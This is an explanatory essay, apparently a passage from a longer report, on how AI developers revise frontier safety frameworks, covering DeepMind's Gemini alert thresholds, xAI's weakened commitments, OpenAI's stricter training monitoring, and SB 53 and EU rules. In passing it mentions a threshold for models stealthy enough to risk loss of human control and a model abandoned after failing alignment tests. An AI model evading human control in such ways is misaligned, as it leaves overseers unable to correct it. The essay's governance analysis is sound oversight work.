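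A company's incentive to be lenient doesn't show that it was lenient. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards while its test score was still below the threshold. But outsiders have good reason to look closely whenever the company that would have to add safeguards also decides whether they are needed.

### An alert that one model reached and its successor did not

Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company then revised its framework in September 2025 and reported two months later that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert threshold. The newer model was not obviously weaker in this area. It did significantly better than its predecessors on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning. Its score on a virology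 test did not change significantly.

The company attributes the new verdict to a framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The company now judges how much additional harm would likely follow from a model's capabilities, whereas before it mainly judged the capabilities themselves. Gemini 3 Pro might well have more knowledge of biology without being much more useful to an attacker. In Google DeepMind's tests, its answers were generally accurate but added little to what was already online and lacked the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need.

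To separate a change in the model from a change in the rule, a reader needs both models' results under both frameworks:

| Model | Alert under the old framework? | Alert under the new framework? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Yes | Not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not stated | No |

Either missing entry would help explain why the verdicts differ. If Deep Think would not have reached the new alert threshold, the revision changed the verdict. If Gemini 3 Pro would not have reached the old one, the model itself was less concerning.

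Two facts count against the suspicious reading. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards for these threats in place, so it gained little from the new verdict. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so the revision didn't clear the model in every domain.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The revision also broadened the framework by adding a critical level for harmful manipulation and requiring a safety case for large internal deployments of models that reach the advanced levels for AI research. Previously, safety cases had been required only for external releases.

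In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels below its critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, explains that a tracked level marks harm that is significant but not severe. A model that reaches one needs its own risk assessment and proportionate safeguards, whereas an alert threshold serves only as an early warning.

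One of the two tracked levels so far is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It covers the same attackers as the critical level but less harm, so it may catch some models that the 2025 revision let through. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control. The commentary supports the idea but criticises the wording, because the framework doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, or which tests would show that a model had reached the stealth level.

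### Two frameworks that became vaguer

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised 2026) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The companies' total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

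Two of the twelve, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare their scores before and after. In February 2025, xAI had promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also weakened a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, saying only that it may do so.

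Google DeepMind removed some of its numbers. Its earlier threshold for AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration, but the revised one refers only to "historical rates". Version 2 named three internal councils responsible for decisions, while version 3 mentions an "appropriate governance function". Version 3 also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Flynn and colleagues describe the sharper definitions in general terms but give no reason for any of these three changes.

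A company could apply a vaguer threshold strictly, so vagueness doesn't necessarily make a threshold more lenient, but nobody outside the company can tell how strictly it is applied. A reader could have checked a claim that progress had not doubled, but with "historical rates" the company can choose which period counts as historical.

The comparison covers published documents, which may differ from what companies do in practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. It also includes only two companies. Even if they had been chosen at random, both weakening some commitments would be consistent with as few as 22% of companies doing so. The researchers treat Anthropic's version 3.0, published before they finished the revised study, as a contrasting case. It removed a major commitment, but the company explained its reasons at length.

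Several companies also let competitors' behaviour affect their own requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause. One careless release could give every other company a reason to relax its requirements, and each company that did so would strengthen the case for the next. OpenAI did say in advance that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge any adjustment publicly, which is better than inventing a reason afterwards.

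### Stricter rules at OpenAI

OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously, it monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

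In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration for now and is still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

"Stronger evidence" has no numerical definition, so outsiders can't check how much stronger it has to be. A stricter rule also means little if every model would have passed it anyway. The best evidence that OpenAI applies a demanding standard is that it abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests.

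### Four tests for a revision

Anyone judging a revision can ask whether the company made it before knowing the result, whether the revision reversed a verdict, whether the company also reported the verdict under the old rule, and who approved the revision.

| Revision | Before the result? | Verdict reversed? | Old verdict reported? | Who approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops the entry-level threshold (February 2026) | No, after Opus 4.6 came close | No, Anthropic had already ruled the model below it | Yes for Opus 4.6 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
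| Anthropic redefines rapid progress (July 2026) | Unclear | The changelog mentions none | Not applicable | The same |
| Google DeepMind revises its biological and related threats (September 2025) | After Deep Think's alert, before Gemini 3 Pro's release | Possibly, for the alert but not the critical level | For Deep Think only | No named body |
| OpenAI tightens its training rules (August 2026) | No, after an incident | No | Not applicable | Not stated |

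Timing is the hardest test to pass because companies train and test models continually, so they nearly always have a relevant result when they revise a threshold. Failing this test matters less when the new rule is stricter. OpenAI's reaction to an incident may have been too narrow, but it didn't help the company get a result it wanted.

A relaxed standard is harder to justify when the change comes just before the standard first applies. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak could cause more easily than a few dishonest employees could. That may be right, but the argument would have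 been much more convincing if Anthropic had made the change a year earlier.

Reporting the old verdict is the most practical of the four tests. A company can apply both the old and new thresholds to its next two or three models and report both results, just as a researcher who departs from a preregistered plan can publish the planned analysis beside the new one. Anthropic could reply that its tests no longer reliably showed whether a model could do entry-level research, but it could then have reported that it was unable to rule the ability out, which is useful information.

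Approval by a board is better than approval by the team that wants to release the model, but a board is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic's trust is a further check, although the company has to consult it about policy changes rather than get its consent. An outsider can hardly apply the tests to xAI's revision, because Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes.

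### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI transparency, requires some developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, these rules apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

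The law doesn't specify which standards or methods a framework must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a developer can replace a demanding threshold with a lenient one as long as it explains why. It could even release a model under the new threshold before the explanation is due.

Violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to Stelling and colleagues, but it remains unclear what counts as one. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A clear justification for a change can still omit the test result that prompted it.

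The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to include a changelog with every update to their framework, giving the version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. They must give the EU's AI Office access to the full updated document within five business days of confirming the update, though the public may see only a summary. They must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that it is no longer adequate or that they aren't following it.

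Neither set of rules requires a company to report how its latest model would have fared under the old threshold, or to get outside approval before relaxing a threshold. Both also leave some doubt about which document they cover. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework for its legal obligations and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic likewise uses other documents for legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, a company could relax a threshold in its voluntary policy without having to justify the change to anyone.
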